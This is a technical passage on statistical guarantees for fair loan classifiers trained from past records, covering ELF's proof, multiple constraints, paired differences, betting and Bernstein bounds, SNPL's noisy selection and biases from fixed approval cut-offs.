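Theorem 2 of Weber and colleagues says that ELF returns a classifier that violates the constraint with probability at most $\delta$. It needs the assumptions that make each weighted outcome unbiased, and it needs the conditions of whichever bound the bank uses. Write $\pi_c$ for the candidate. Then

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))>0\big)=\Pr\big(g(\pi_c)>0,\;U\le 0\big)\le \Pr\big(g(\pi_c)>U\big)\le\delta .$$

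The first step holds because No Solution Found counts as fair, so a violation can occur only if ELF returns the candidate, which it does only when $U \le 0$. The second step holds because if $g(\pi_c) > 0$ and $U \le 0$, then $g(\pi_c) > U$, which means the upper bound $U$ was too low.

The last step depends on the split. If the selection set is held fixed, the candidate is fixed too, and the test records are a fresh sample that had no influence on the choice. Each group A record in the test set then gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's $g$, so the bound comes out too low with probability at most $\delta$. Since this is true for every possible selection set, it is true overall. Weber and colleagues leave this step implicit in their proof and note only that the candidate belongs to the set of permitted classifiers.

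Testing a classifier on the same records used to choose it would invalidate the test. Suppose the search compares 1,000 classifiers that would each leave group A with a true mean of 0.52, slightly below the threshold of 0.53. With 1,000 group A records, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.018. A classifier passes if its estimate is at least 0.56, so each has a 1.4 percent chance of passing. If their errors were independent, the highest of the 1,000 estimates would typically be near 0.578, and the classifier with that estimate would almost certainly pass. On fresh records, that same classifier would again have only a 1.4 percent chance. Real classifiers tend to resemble one another, so their errors are not independent and the effect is weaker, but the highest estimate is still biased upward.

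Algorithm 3, Weber and colleagues' pseudocode for several constraints, contains a line that would cause this problem. The loop that computes the estimates for the test runs over all $n$ records, although the algorithm has just split them. The line is probably a misprint, because their version for a single constraint loops over the test set only, and the first lemma in the proof assumes the same. Theorem 2 would not cover software that implemented the line as printed. With a 60/40 split, three fifths of the records in such a test would already have been used to choose the candidate.

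A similar problem arises if the bank tries again after a failure. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same search and test for a different task in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. They explain that they never test a second candidate because each further test is another chance to err. If the bank adjusts its settings and reruns ELF up to ten times on the same split, the limit on the probability of an unfair result rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The bank can keep the limit at 0.05 by planning for ten attempts and testing each at 0.005, as long as it learns nothing from the test set except that the previous candidate failed.

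### Several constraints at once

The bank may also want to protect group B or add a constraint for applicants over 60. In that case, ELF computes a separate upper bound for each constraint and returns the candidate only if every bound is at most zero. Theorem 2 applies to each constraint separately, so the probability of returning a classifier that violates constraint $j$ is at most $\delta_j$.

With five constraints at 0.05 each, the probability of returning a classifier that violates at least one is at most 0.05, rather than the 0.25 obtained by adding the probabilities. To see why, hold the selection set fixed again, so that there is a single candidate. If it meets all the constraints, returning it is not an error. If it violates constraint $j$, it must pass every test to be returned, including test $j$, which it passes with probability at most $\delta_j$. In either case, the probability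 of returning a violating classifier is at most the largest $\delta_j$, and averaging over all selection sets doesn't change that. The bank can therefore add constraints without dividing its tolerance among them, but No Solution Found becomes more likely because a fair candidate has more tests to pass.

With several constraints, the search can also favor a classifier that looks likely to fail. In the printed version, such a classifier has a cost of $\ell_{\max}$ plus the sum of all its predicted bounds, so a large negative bound on one constraint can outweigh a positive bound on another. Suppose the bank measures savings in dollars, and a classifier's predicted bounds are +50 for group A and −400 for group B. Its cost is about −350, far below that of any classifier that looks likely to pass, whose cost is just an error rate. ELF would choose it and then probably reject it in the test. RobinHood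 avoids this by counting only the positive bounds. As with the predicted margin, the flaw makes the bank miss out on usable classifiers, but the guarantee still holds.

### What the tolerance means

An unfair candidate's probability of passing the t test depends on how unfair it is. The next table gives a candidate's approximate probability of passing with 1,000 group A test records, assuming the same standard deviation throughout.

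| Candidate's true mean for A | Meets the constraint? | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | no | 0.05% |
| 0.520 | no | 1.4% |
| 0.530 | yes, exactly | 5% |
| 0.550 | yes | 29% |
| 0.565 | yes | 61% |
| 0.600 | yes | 99% |

An unfair candidate has close to a 5 percent chance of passing the test only if it is just below the threshold. Seriously harmful candidates pass much less often, so $\delta$ overstates the risk for most unfair candidates.

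However, the share of returned classifiers that are unfair can be far larger than $\delta$. Suppose every candidate that the search can find has a true mean of 0.52. ELF then returns a classifier in 1.4 percent of runs, well within the tolerance, but every classifier it returns is unfair. Now suppose the search proposes a candidate at 0.52 in 80 percent of runs and one at 0.55 in the rest. About 1.1 percent of all runs return an unfair classifier and 5.9 percent return a fair one, so roughly 16 percent of the returned classifiers are unfair. The bank can't calculate this share from its records, because it can't tell from them how often its search proposes fair candidates.

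Descriptions of these algorithms can easily mislead readers on this point. Luo and colleagues write that any model their algorithm learns is fair with probability at least $1-\delta$, but this is correct only if No Solution Found counts as a model. A bank that receives a classifier would probably take the claim to be about that classifier.

The tolerance also applies to each run separately. If a bank retrains its classifier every year for 20 years with $\delta = 0.05$, the expected number of unfair classifiers can be as high as one.

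$\delta$ also doesn't apply to individual applicants or to parts of a group. Suppose a new classifier approves 60 percent of the low-score applicants in group A and all of the high-score ones. With the percentages from the earlier example, the share of low-score applicants whose savings grow falls from 42 to 38 percent, while the share among high-score applicants rises from 64 to 70 percent. The group's mean rises from 0.53 to 0.54, so the classifier meets the constraint even though it leaves half of the group worse off on average. Weber and colleagues allow constraints on any subset defined by features, label and group, so the bank can guard against this by adding a separate constraint for low-score applicants. They also suggest replacing the mean with another statistic, such as the median or the average outcome of the worst-off, for which other researchers have developed suitable bounds.

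### Finding a fair classifier with enough records

Theorem 3 of Weber and colleagues is the consistency result mentioned earlier:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Pr\big(a(D)\neq\text{NSF},\;g(a(D))\le 0\big)=1 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of records. The result needs three assumptions beyond those of Theorem 2:

- Similar classifiers have similar costs, except for jumps at the borders between a countable number of regions.
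- At least one available classifier beats the threshold by more than the small constant $\xi$.
- The loss measured on the selection set converges to the true loss.

The proof follows the algorithm's two stages. As the number of records grows, the margins shrink to zero and the predicted bounds approach the true values of $g$. The search then still penalizes unfair classifiers but no longer penalizes the fair one that the second assumption provides. It therefore selects a candidate that is fair by some fixed amount, and this candidate passes the test once the test's margin is smaller than that amount.

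One step of the printed proof wrongly assumes that every classifier with $g$ above $-\xi/2$ is penalized. The algorithm stops penalizing at $-\xi/4$, so a classifier with $g = -0.4\xi$ is eventually not penalized. Moving the proof's cut-off to $-\xi/8$ seems to fix this, because classifiers below it still pass the test, which only requires a bound below zero.

The second assumption matters for a bank that wants to do no harm. If $\tau$ is the group's average under the old classifier, the old classifier's $g$ is exactly zero, and it would pass the test only about 5 percent of the time. ELF needs a classifier that is strictly better for group A. If the old one is already the best available for the group, Theorem 3 does not apply, and ELF will usually return No Solution Found. A bank that would accept an equally good classifier has to set the threshold slightly below the old average.

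Theorem 3 doesn't specify how many records are enough. The formulas for the bounds give a partial answer, since the number of test records needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the candidate's mean and the threshold. If the new classifier improved group A's mean by 0.0175 instead of 0.035, the t bound would need about 2,900 test records instead of 722. The theorem also assumes that the search finds the classifier with the lowest cost. In their experiments, Weber and colleagues used CMA-ES, which tries batches of parameter settings and concentrates later batches around the best ones. It often works well but can miss the optimum no matter how many records there are.

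### Gaps and ratios between groups

So far, each constraint has compared one group's average with a fixed number. A bank might instead want to limit the gap between two groups:

$$g(\pi)=\Big|\,\mathbf{E}[I^{\pi}\mid T=A]-\mathbf{E}[I^{\pi}\mid T=B]\,\Big|-\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable difference. No single record provides an unbiased estimate of this $g$, because a record belongs to only one group and because the absolute value of an estimate is not an unbiased estimate of the absolute value. RobinHood, the forerunner of ELF, has a method for such cases. The user writes $g$ as an arithmetic expression made up of simple averages. RobinHood computes a confidence interval for each average and carries the intervals through the expression, one operation at a time, until it has an upper bound on $g$.

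Suppose the interval for group A is 0.535 to 0.595 and the interval for group B is 0.60 to 0.64. The difference A minus B is smallest when A is at its lower limit and B at its upper limit, and largest in the opposite case. It therefore lies between −0.105 and −0.005, and its absolute value lies between 0.005 and 0.105. If $\varepsilon = 0.12$, the upper bound on $g$ is −0.015 and the candidate passes. If $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the upper bound is +0.005 and the algorithm returns No Solution Found, even though the estimated gap is 0.055.

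RobinHood handles other operations similarly. For a product, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of the limits. For a reciprocal, it inverts the limits and swaps them. Together, these rules bound a ratio, so the bank could require that group A's average be at least 80 percent of group B's. With the same intervals, the ratio is at least 0.535/0.64 ≈ 0.836, so the candidate passes. If the interval for B contained zero, as it might for savings net of debt, the ratio could be anything and no candidate could pass.

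The final bound is valid whenever all the intervals are correct at once. RobinHood therefore divides $\delta$ equally among the averages in an expression, so each group's interval in the gap example gets $\delta/2$. The division is needed here, though not across separate constraints, because an error in either average can let an unfair candidate pass the test.

Carrying intervals through an expression gives a valid interval, but often a wider one than necessary. It allows for group A's average being at one end of its interval while group B's is at the opposite end of its own, which is unlikely for independent samples. In the example, the margins of 0.03 and 0.02 add up to 0.05 for the difference, whereas a standard calculation at the same confidence level gives about 0.036. Part of the tolerance $\delta$ can also go unused when the constraint limits an absolute gap. Luo and colleagues compute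 one interval for the difference between two groups and allow an error probability of $\delta/2$ at each end. Allowing $\delta$ at each end would be enough to limit unfair results, because the gap can be too large in only one direction, and a violating candidate would pass only if the bound on that side were wrong.

Weber and colleagues explain how ELF can use RobinHood's method. ELF still estimates each group's expected outcome with importance weights, and it combines the intervals using RobinHood's rules. The bank can also add static criteria, such as similar false positive rates, or a minimum accuracy. These need no weights, because the bank can calculate them from the labels and the new classifier's predictions. The bank should not constrain only the gap between the groups, because a classifier can also narrow it by making group B worse off. Setting a minimum expected outcome for each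 group prevents this.

### Software and later uses of the scheme

In *Seldonian Toolkit* (2023), Hoag, Kostas and colleagues present free software that implements the general scheme. It consists of a library that trains and tests models, a second library for comparing the results with those of other methods, and a graphical interface in which users put together constraints from ready-made parts. To limit the difference in approval rates between men and women to 15 percentage points, for example, a user enters

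$$\texttt{abs((PR | [Male]) - (PR | [Female])) - 0.15 <= 0}$$

along with a value of $\delta$, where PR stands for the positive rate. This puts into practice the division of labor between user and designer that Thomas and colleagues had in mind. Hoag and colleagues mention long-term fairness only as a possible extension, so a bank could not count on the 2023 version to enforce ELF's constraint without additional programming. According to the project's website, Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, the software works only with parametric models, such as neural networks and linear models. It cannot train random forests or support vector machines, though users can include them in comparisons.

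*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood is hard to apply to large datasets with many features, because it searches by trial and error and requires a high-probability guarantee. The paper also argues that RobinHood may force severe trade-offs between performance and fairness. ELF uses the same kind of search, so it may also be hard to apply to large datasets. But the proof of Theorem 2 holds for any search method, so a designer can use a faster one without weakening the guarantee. The extra data needed for high confidence is harder to avoid, as the difference between 722 and 2,174 test records suggests.

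Luo and colleagues replaced the search with gradient descent, which adjusts all of a model's parameters at each step in the direction that reduces the loss. Their algorithm, FRG, can therefore train neural networks with many parameters. It learns representations, which are processed versions of the original data that other people can use for their own prediction tasks. A bank might supply such representations to several departments without knowing what each will predict. FRG aims to ensure that no model built on them can have positive prediction rates that differ between two groups by more than $\varepsilon$. This criterion is static, so FRG needs neither delayed outcomes nor importance weights.

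FRG cannot test every model that someone might build later. Instead, it trains an adversary, a model that tries to guess each person's group from the representation. Luo and colleagues prove that the gap in a binary model's positive rates equals

$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,S)|}{\mathrm{Var}(S)},$$

where $\hat Y$ is the model's prediction and $S$ is the person's group, coded as 0 or 1. The best possible adversary therefore produces the largest gap that any model could produce. FRG trains its adversary on the selection set, computes an upper bound on the adversary's gap from the test set, and returns either the representation or No Solution Found. The proof assumes that the adversary is the best possible one, while in practice FRG can only approximate it. If a more capable model can detect group membership where the trained adversary could not, a representation may pass the test and still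 allow a gap larger than $\varepsilon$.

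## Getting a guarantee from fewer records

The proof of ELF's guarantee assumes that the threshold $\tau$ is a fixed number, but a bank that wants group A to do no worse than before has to estimate it. In both the loan example and the experiments, Weber and colleagues set $\tau$ to the group's average outcome in the same records that ELF learns from. This average has sampling error, which neither of ELF's upper bounds accounts for.

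How much this matters depends on which records go into the average. Suppose the bank computes it from 1,500 records and tests candidates on a separate 1,000. A candidate just below the true old average passes the t test about 9 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Weber and colleagues' formula averages all of the group's records, including the test set. A lucky test set therefore raises both the threshold and the candidate's estimate, so the errors partly cancel. In the group A example, with 2,500 records of which 1,000 are in the test set, such a candidate passes about 2.4 percent of the time.

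The bank can't rely on this cancellation. For a candidate near the threshold, the failure rate exceeds $\delta$ if outcomes under the new classifier have less than half the variance they had under the old one. For example, suppose the old classifier approved half of all applicants at random, and that those it refused ended up with 1,000 dollars while those it approved ended up with either nothing or 2,000. Refusing everyone keeps the average at 1,000 dollars but removes all the variation, and a classifier slightly worse than that passes about 7 percent of the time. The formula also leaks information from the test set into the search for a candidate, because the search takes $\tau$ as an input and $\tau$ now depends on the test set.

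### Comparing the two classifiers directly

The bank can avoid estimating a threshold by computing a paired difference for each record:

$$d=\left(\frac{\pi(X,\hat Y^{\beta})}{\beta(X,\hat Y^{\beta})}-1\right)I^{\beta}.$$

The difference $d$ is the weighted outcome minus the recorded one. Its expected value within group A is the new classifier's mean outcome minus the old classifier's, so the constraint becomes $g(\pi)=-\mathbf{E}[d\mid T=A]\le 0$. Every test record gives an unbiased estimate of this $g$, so the proof of Theorem 2 still applies. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to compare new policies with a baseline, which need not be the policy that produced the records.

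In the group A example, the weights minus one are −0.5 for low-score approvals, 0.33 for low-score refusals, 0.125 for high-score approvals and −0.5 for high-score refusals. Over 1,000 records, the applicants whose savings grew contribute −30, +50, +35 and −20, in that order. They sum to 35, or 0.035 per record, which is the difference between 0.565 and 0.53.

The paired difference also varies much less than the weighted outcome. Its standard deviation is 0.212, compared with 0.572, because most of the luck in the recorded outcomes affects both classifiers' estimates equally. All differences lie between −1/2 and 1/3, a range of 5/6. For an even chance of passing, the t bound (in its normal approximation) and Hoeffding's inequality now require

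$$m\ge\left(\frac{1.645\times 0.212}{0.035}\right)^2\approx 99,\qquad
m\ge\frac{(5/6)^2\ln 20}{2\,(0.035)^2}\approx 850$$

test records from group A, down from 722 and 2,174. An 80 percent chance of passing with the t bound takes about 226 test records instead of 1,650. The earlier figures assumed that the bank somehow knew the old average exactly, so the paired test needs fewer records and also drops an unrealistic assumption.

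With paired differences, a candidate identical to the old classifier gets a difference of zero on every record. It therefore always passes if the bound only has to be at most zero, whereas it had only a 5 percent chance of passing against a known threshold. Pairing helps little when the classifiers are very different. For the rarely approved applicants in the earlier example, it only reduces a weight of 100 to 99.

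### Sharper bounds

The margin from Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how much the estimates actually vary. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, note that collecting more data does not remove this kind of inefficiency. If the assumed spread is twice the true spread, the margin is at least twice as wide as necessary at every sample size.

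Empirical Bernstein bounds use the observed variance as well. A common version has the margin

$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{3(b-a)\ln(3/\delta)}{m}.$$

The range $b-a$ appears only in the second term, which shrinks faster than the first as records accumulate. Like Hoeffding's inequality, this bound holds at any sample size.

Betting tests can do better still. The bank starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each test record in turn that the new classifier is better. After a record with difference $d_i$, its wealth becomes

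$$K_i=K_{i-1}\,(1+\lambda d_i).$$

In the example, no difference is below −0.5, so a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 2 keeps wealth from going negative. The new classifier passes if wealth reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for a tolerance $\delta$ of 0.05. If the new classifier is no better than the old one, every bet is fair or unfavorable, so expected wealth never exceeds 1 and the probability of ever reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$.

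The bank must set each stake before it looks at the record it is betting on, and it can use ELF's selection set to choose a good stake. In the group A example, the best fixed stake is about 0.64. With that stake, a low-score refusal followed by savings growth multiplies wealth by 1.21, a low-score approval followed by savings growth multiplies it by 0.68, and an applicant whose savings did not grow leaves it unchanged. Wealth typically reaches 20 after about 250 records.

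The next table shows approximately how many test records each of the four methods needs for a candidate that is 0.035 better than required to have an even chance of passing. Only the normal approximation needs a large sample to be valid.

| Quantity tested | Normal approximation | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting, best fixed stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted outcome, known threshold | 722 | 2,174 | 3,050 | 1,590 |
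| Paired difference | 99 | 850 | 774 | 250 |
| Weighted outcome, weights up to 100 | 110,000 | 12 million | 400,000 | 230,000 |

The empirical Bernstein bound needs more records than Hoeffding's in the first row, where the estimates vary almost as much as their range permits. It needs far fewer in the last row, where rare approvals widen the range but most estimates are zero. The betting method needs fewer than either bound in all three rows, but in the first two it still needs more than twice as many as the normal approximation.

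Two recent methods close this gap in large samples. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, adjust each stake based on the current wealth and the number of records left. They prove that the resulting interval is valid at any sample size and that, for independent draws from one population, its width approaches that of the normal approximation. The estimates need not be independent, as long as each has the same expected value given the earlier ones. This could help a bank that changed its approval probabilities in response to earlier applicants. If the bank logged the probability it used for each decision, the weighted outcomes still have the right expected value, even though they are no longer independent.

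The other method goes back to a test that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 without a proof that it was valid. According to Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, Vlassis and Thomas have now proved that it is. It applies to independent nonnegative values $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and tests whether their means are at most 1. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the bank can use $x_i=1+d_i$, which is never negative and has a mean above 1 exactly when the new classifier is better. The p-value is

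$$K=\Pr\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_iD_i\le 1\right),$$

where $D_0,\dots,D_m$ are random shares that add up to 1, drawn uniformly from all possible divisions. The share $D_0$ goes to an extra value of zero, which makes the test slightly stricter. The candidate passes if $K\le\delta$. The bank doesn't need to know the largest possible weight, since the theorem asks only for independent, nonnegative values.

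Ming and colleagues prove that the confidence interval based on this test also matches the normal approximation in the limit. In their simulations, it was always the shortest of the intervals they compared. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, however, found their own method competitive with it, and better with extra randomness. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides Python and R packages that compute Gaffke's interval for variables with a limited set of values. These packages would work well for the group A example, since $1+d$ can only be 0.5, 1, 1.125 or 1.33.

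Savings in dollars have no natural maximum, so most of these bounds do not apply to them directly. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada construct intervals for unbounded data that are valid at any sample size, but the user must supply a limit on how heavy the tails are. In their simulations with 1,000 observations, the new intervals were about 23% narrower than the classical ones when the true standard deviation was half the assumed limit, and slightly wider when it equaled the limit. A bank could not verify such a limit from its records alone, so it may prefer to cap savings at some figure and define the constraint on the capped amount.

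Betting also helps with outcomes that arrive gradually. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) and *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) apply it to importance-weighted outcomes and obtain bounds that remain valid however often the user checks them. With such a bound, a bank could test one fixed candidate every month as new two-year outcomes come in and stop as soon as it passes, which would not be valid with an ordinary t test. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) instead uses a betting bound to choose the policy with the highest lower bound.

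### Predicting outcomes without trusting the prediction

The importance weights average 1 when the recorded probabilities are right, so the bank can subtract any constant $c$ from every outcome without changing the expected paired difference. With $c=0.5$, a record with weight $w$ contributes $(w-1)(I-0.5)$. In the group A example, this reduces the number of test records needed from 99 to 61 with the normal approximation, from 850 to 306 with Hoeffding's inequality, and from 250 to about 139 with betting.

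Doubly robust estimation extends this idea by subtracting a separate prediction for each person. Let $q(x,\hat y)$ be a model's prediction of the outcome for someone with features $x$ who receives decision $\hat y$. The estimate of the new classifier's outcome is

$$\hat I_{\text{DR}}=\sum_{\hat y}\pi(X,\hat y)\,q(X,\hat y)+w\left(I^{\beta}-q(X,\hat Y^{\beta})\right).$$

The sum is the model's forecast under the new classifier, and the last term uses the recorded outcome to correct the model's error. The estimate is unbiased if either the decision probabilities or the model is right, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust.

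*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the smallest variance that such an estimate can reach in large samples without assuming a particular form for the outcome model:

$$\mathbf{E}\left[w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(I\mid X,\hat Y)\right]+\mathrm{Var}\left(q(X,\pi)\right).$$

Here $q(X,\pi)$ is the expected outcome for a person with features $X$ under the new classifier. The first term comes from chance, which no model can predict, and the second from differences between people. With a known threshold, a perfect model would lower the number of test records required in the group A example from 722 to about 590. With paired differences, the test would require 58 records, only slightly fewer than the 61 required after subtracting 0.5. Whether an applicant's savings grow is largely chance in this example, so a model can predict little of it.

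The gain could be much larger for savings in dollars. Suppose savings average $5,000 with a standard deviation of $4,000, the features explain 90 percent of the variance, and the weights are unrelated to savings. Subtracting the average would then cut the number of records needed for a paired test to about two fifths of the original, and subtracting a good prediction instead would cut it to about one twenty-fifth.

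If the bank knows the old classifier's probabilities and fits the model on the selection set alone, each test record gives an independent, unbiased estimate. Hoeffding's inequality and betting then still give a guarantee at any sample size, provided the bank knows the limits they require. Cho and colleagues instead fit models on different parts of the data in rotation, so that every record contributes to the estimate, and rely on a normal approximation. Their guarantee for this version holds only as the number of records grows, and assumes that the fitted models approach the true expected outcomes.

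Subtracting a constant or a prediction can also make large weights more dangerous. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the plain paired difference is never below −1, and the rare large values are all positive. A test set that lacks them gives an estimate that is too low, which is the safe direction. But after subtracting 0.5, an approval with a weight of 100 and no growth in savings contributes −49.5. If the test set lacks such cases, the t bound can fail as it did with negative outcomes.

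### Choosing and testing on the same records

A bank that uses 60 percent of its records to search for a classifier has 40 percent left to test it. To use all of them for both, it needs a bound that holds even when the same records were used to choose the classifier. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, work from 2024 achieves this by smoothing the importance weights logarithmically. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, combines smoothed weights with PAC-Bayesian bounds, which hold simultaneously for every probability distribution over a set of policies. These bounds include a penalty that grows as the chosen distribution moves further from one fixed before seeing the data.

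SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) instead adds random noise to the selection. Cho and colleagues designed it for companies that want to improve one outcome, the goal, without harming others, the guardrails. A bank could take profit as the goal and group A's savings as the guardrail, counting everyone outside the group as zero. SNPL requires outcomes between 0 and 1 and data from an experiment with known decision probabilities. The experiment must have given every person at least some minimum probability of each possible decision, so records from a lender with a fixed cut-off don't qualify.

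The user supplies a finite list of policies, a baseline and a tolerance $\delta$. For each guardrail, the user can also allow a proportional decline, such as 5 percent, or none at all. SNPL then goes through six steps:

1. Lower the tolerance from $\delta$ to a stricter level $\delta'$, to pay for using the same records twice.
2. Draw a random cut-off from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero.
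3. Take the next policy on the list. Using all the records, compute a lower confidence bound at level $\delta'$ for its improvement over the lowest acceptable value of each guardrail. The smallest of these bounds is the policy's score.
4. Add fresh Laplace noise to the score. If the result exceeds the random cut-off, put the policy on a shortlist. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the shortlist has $k$ policies or the list runs out.
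5. Recompute the lower bounds for the shortlisted policies without noise, at level $\delta'$, allowing for the number of policies and guardrails.
6. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, return the one with the best estimated goal outcome. If there is none, return the baseline.

(The printed pseudocode uses the original tolerance in one line of the final check, but the proof needs the stricter level there.)

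The noise makes the selection stable. If someone replaced a single record, the probability of any particular shortlist would change by a factor of at most $e^{\gamma/\sqrt n}$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant set by the user and $n$ is the number of records. A shortlist that depends so little on each record cannot exploit the luck in the whole file very much. Cho and colleagues use a result from research on privacy to turn this into a correction:

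$$\delta'=\max_{0<s<\delta}\;(\delta-s)\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}-\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/s)}{2}}\right).$$

If the bounds for the shortlist were computed on an independent set of records, they would fail with probability at most $\delta'$. Reusing the original records multiplies this probability by at most the inverse of the exponential factor and adds at most $s$, so the total is at most $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the stricter level $\delta'$ is about 0.040.

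This widens the margin much less than correcting for every policy on the list would. A normal bound corrected for 2,949 policies, the number in Cho and colleagues' main experiment, has a margin of about 4.15 standard errors, with the standard error computed from all the records. In the same units, the margin is about 2.65 for SNPL with a shortlist of ten and one guardrail, and 2.60 for ELF's 60/40 split, which tests one candidate on 40 percent of the data. SNPL's advantage over such a split is therefore that it can approve any of ten policies instead of one, since its margin is slightly wider.

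The noise is a more serious problem. Its scale in step 4 is $4Bk\sqrt n/\gamma$, where $B$ limits how much one record can change a score. In the main experiment, each of two treatments had a probability of one half, $k$ was 10 and $\gamma$ was 0.1. With these values, Cho and colleagues' formula gives a $B$ of at least $8/n$, so the noise scale is at least $3{,}200/\sqrt n$. With 13,000 records this is about 28, while the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the scale to 0.01 would take about 100 billion records. With a realistic number of records, the shortlist is therefore close to a random sample from the top of the list.

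The guarantee still holds, because no selection method is more stable than random selection. But SNPL is then useful only if many of the listed policies are already good. In the main experiment they probably were, because Cho and colleagues had built the list with most of a dataset of about 1.2 million observations and kept only about 13,000 for SNPL. SNPL uses all of its records for both selection and testing, but building the list still requires other records. A bank that adopts SNPL should list its most promising policies first, ranking them with data that SNPL will not use.

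The final step also doesn't need a convention like counting No Solution Found as fair. SNPL defines safety relative to the baseline and allows equal performance or a limited decline, so the baseline always meets the constraint.

### Objections to high-confidence tests

In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues argue that RobinHood is too conservative and that its trial-and-error search scales poorly. If no policy has an upper bound on unfairness within the limit, RobinHood minimizes the bound and ignores reward. Guo and colleagues say this can give very poor results when the limit is strict.

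One of their own test cases illustrates the first objection. It has 1,876 records, four possible actions and a limit of 0.03 on the gap in average reward between two groups. Suppose the old policy chose actions at random, the groups are equally large and the average reward is about 0.5. Even if a test used all the records, an importance-weighted estimate of the gap would have a margin of error of about 0.10, so a policy with no gap would usually fail. Failing such a policy is conservative, but the records cannot show that its gap is below 0.03, whatever search method is used.

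Guo and colleagues' alternative, GC-PG, maximizes average reward by gradient ascent and penalizes gaps above the limit. It first fits a model of rewards to the records. At each step, it adjusts the policy, computes a doubly robust estimate of each group's average reward, and raises the penalty if the gap exceeds the limit or lowers it otherwise. Suppose group B averages 0.70, group A averages 0.60 and the limit is 0.05. The penalty rises, and once it reaches 0.2, the algorithm counts B's rewards at 0.8 of their value and A's at 1.2. The policy then shifts toward decisions that help group A. If the penalty exceeded 1, B's rewards would count negatively, so harming B would raise the quantity being maximized. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and a cap on the penalty below 1 prevents it.

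The user can set the limit equal to the gap under the old policy, so the new policy should not widen that gap. With more than two groups, GC-PG adjusts only the pair with the largest gap at each step, so it does not need a separate penalty for every pair.

Guo and colleagues prove that GC-PG approaches a stationary point, where small changes in the policy no longer improve average reward. One part of the remaining error shrinks as the number of steps grows, and the other shrinks as the number of records grows. This theorem doesn't bound the probability that the true gap exceeds the limit. If an algorithm stops when its estimated gap equals the limit, and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the true gap will exceed the limit about half the time. In several of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the average gap ended up above the limit.

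The objection about scale is easier to answer because ELF's guarantee holds for any search method. A bank could use GC-PG for the search and then test the result on separate records. It would still get No Solution Found whenever it had too few records for the limit it wanted.

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, also learn from past records without setting a tolerance for violations. They want similar people in different groups to receive the same decisions and have the same expected outcomes. Sometimes both aims can be met. Suppose that, among applicants with the same features, a loan leads to growth in savings for 60 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B, while a refusal leads to growth for 50 percent of A and 40 percent of B. Approving half of each group gives both a growth rate of 55 percent. The aims would conflict if group A did worse both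 with and without a loan, because no equal approval rate could then equalize the outcomes. Bian and colleagues prove that a policy can be fair in both senses only if, for every set of features, no group has the better expected outcome under both decisions.

When no such policy exists, their method looks for the best compromises. It measures unfairness in decisions, $\Delta_1$, and in outcomes, $\Delta_2$, and minimizes

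$$\max\{\alpha\Delta_1,\,(1-\alpha)\Delta_2\}$$

for many values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, breaking near-ties by the sum $\Delta_1+\Delta_2$. This produces an estimate of the Pareto set, the policies for which one kind of unfairness can fall only if the other rises. From this set, the method picks the policy with the highest expected reward. A small slack parameter widens the set to allow for estimation error.

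Bian and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's reward approaches that of the best policy in the true Pareto set as records accumulate. Their guarantee, unlike ELF's, requires regression models that predict outcomes increasingly well. The method also has no fixed limit on unfairness, so it returns a policy even if every available one treats group A badly.

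## When the records cannot show what decisions cause

Sharper bounds reduce the number of records a bank needs, but they all depend on the bank's estimates being right on average. If the estimates are biased, more records only make the bank more certain of a wrong figure. In lending, the usual causes of this bias are a fixed cut-off for approval and loan officers who act on information that is not recorded. A related problem affects accuracy because the bank finds out who repays only among the people it approved.

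### Fixed cut-offs

The softmax layers that Weber and colleagues mention ensure overlap only if the bank samples its decisions at random from the layers' probabilities. The group A example shows how wrong the estimate can otherwise be. Suppose the layer again gives low-score applicants a 0.4 probability of approval and high-score applicants 0.8, but the bank approves everyone whose probability is above 0.5. It then refuses all low-score applicants and approves all high-score ones, and savings grow for 60 percent of the group. The new classifier from the earlier example would now do harm, because its true mean of 0.565 is below 0.6.

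| Probabilities used for the old classifier | Weight, low-score refusal | Weight, high-score approval | Estimated mean | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs (0.6 and 0.8) | 1.33 | 1.125 | 0.727 | 1.23 |
| Actual probabilities (1 and 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.515 | 0.85 |

With the softmax outputs, the harmful classifier looks much better than the old one, and ELF would almost certainly return it if the file were large. Using the actual probabilities is safe here but useless, because no weight can exceed 1. If outcomes are never negative, no new classifier can then get a higher estimate than the old one's recorded average, so a bank that sets the threshold at that average would nearly always get No Solution Found. In both cases, the average weight is far enough from 1 to reveal the problem.

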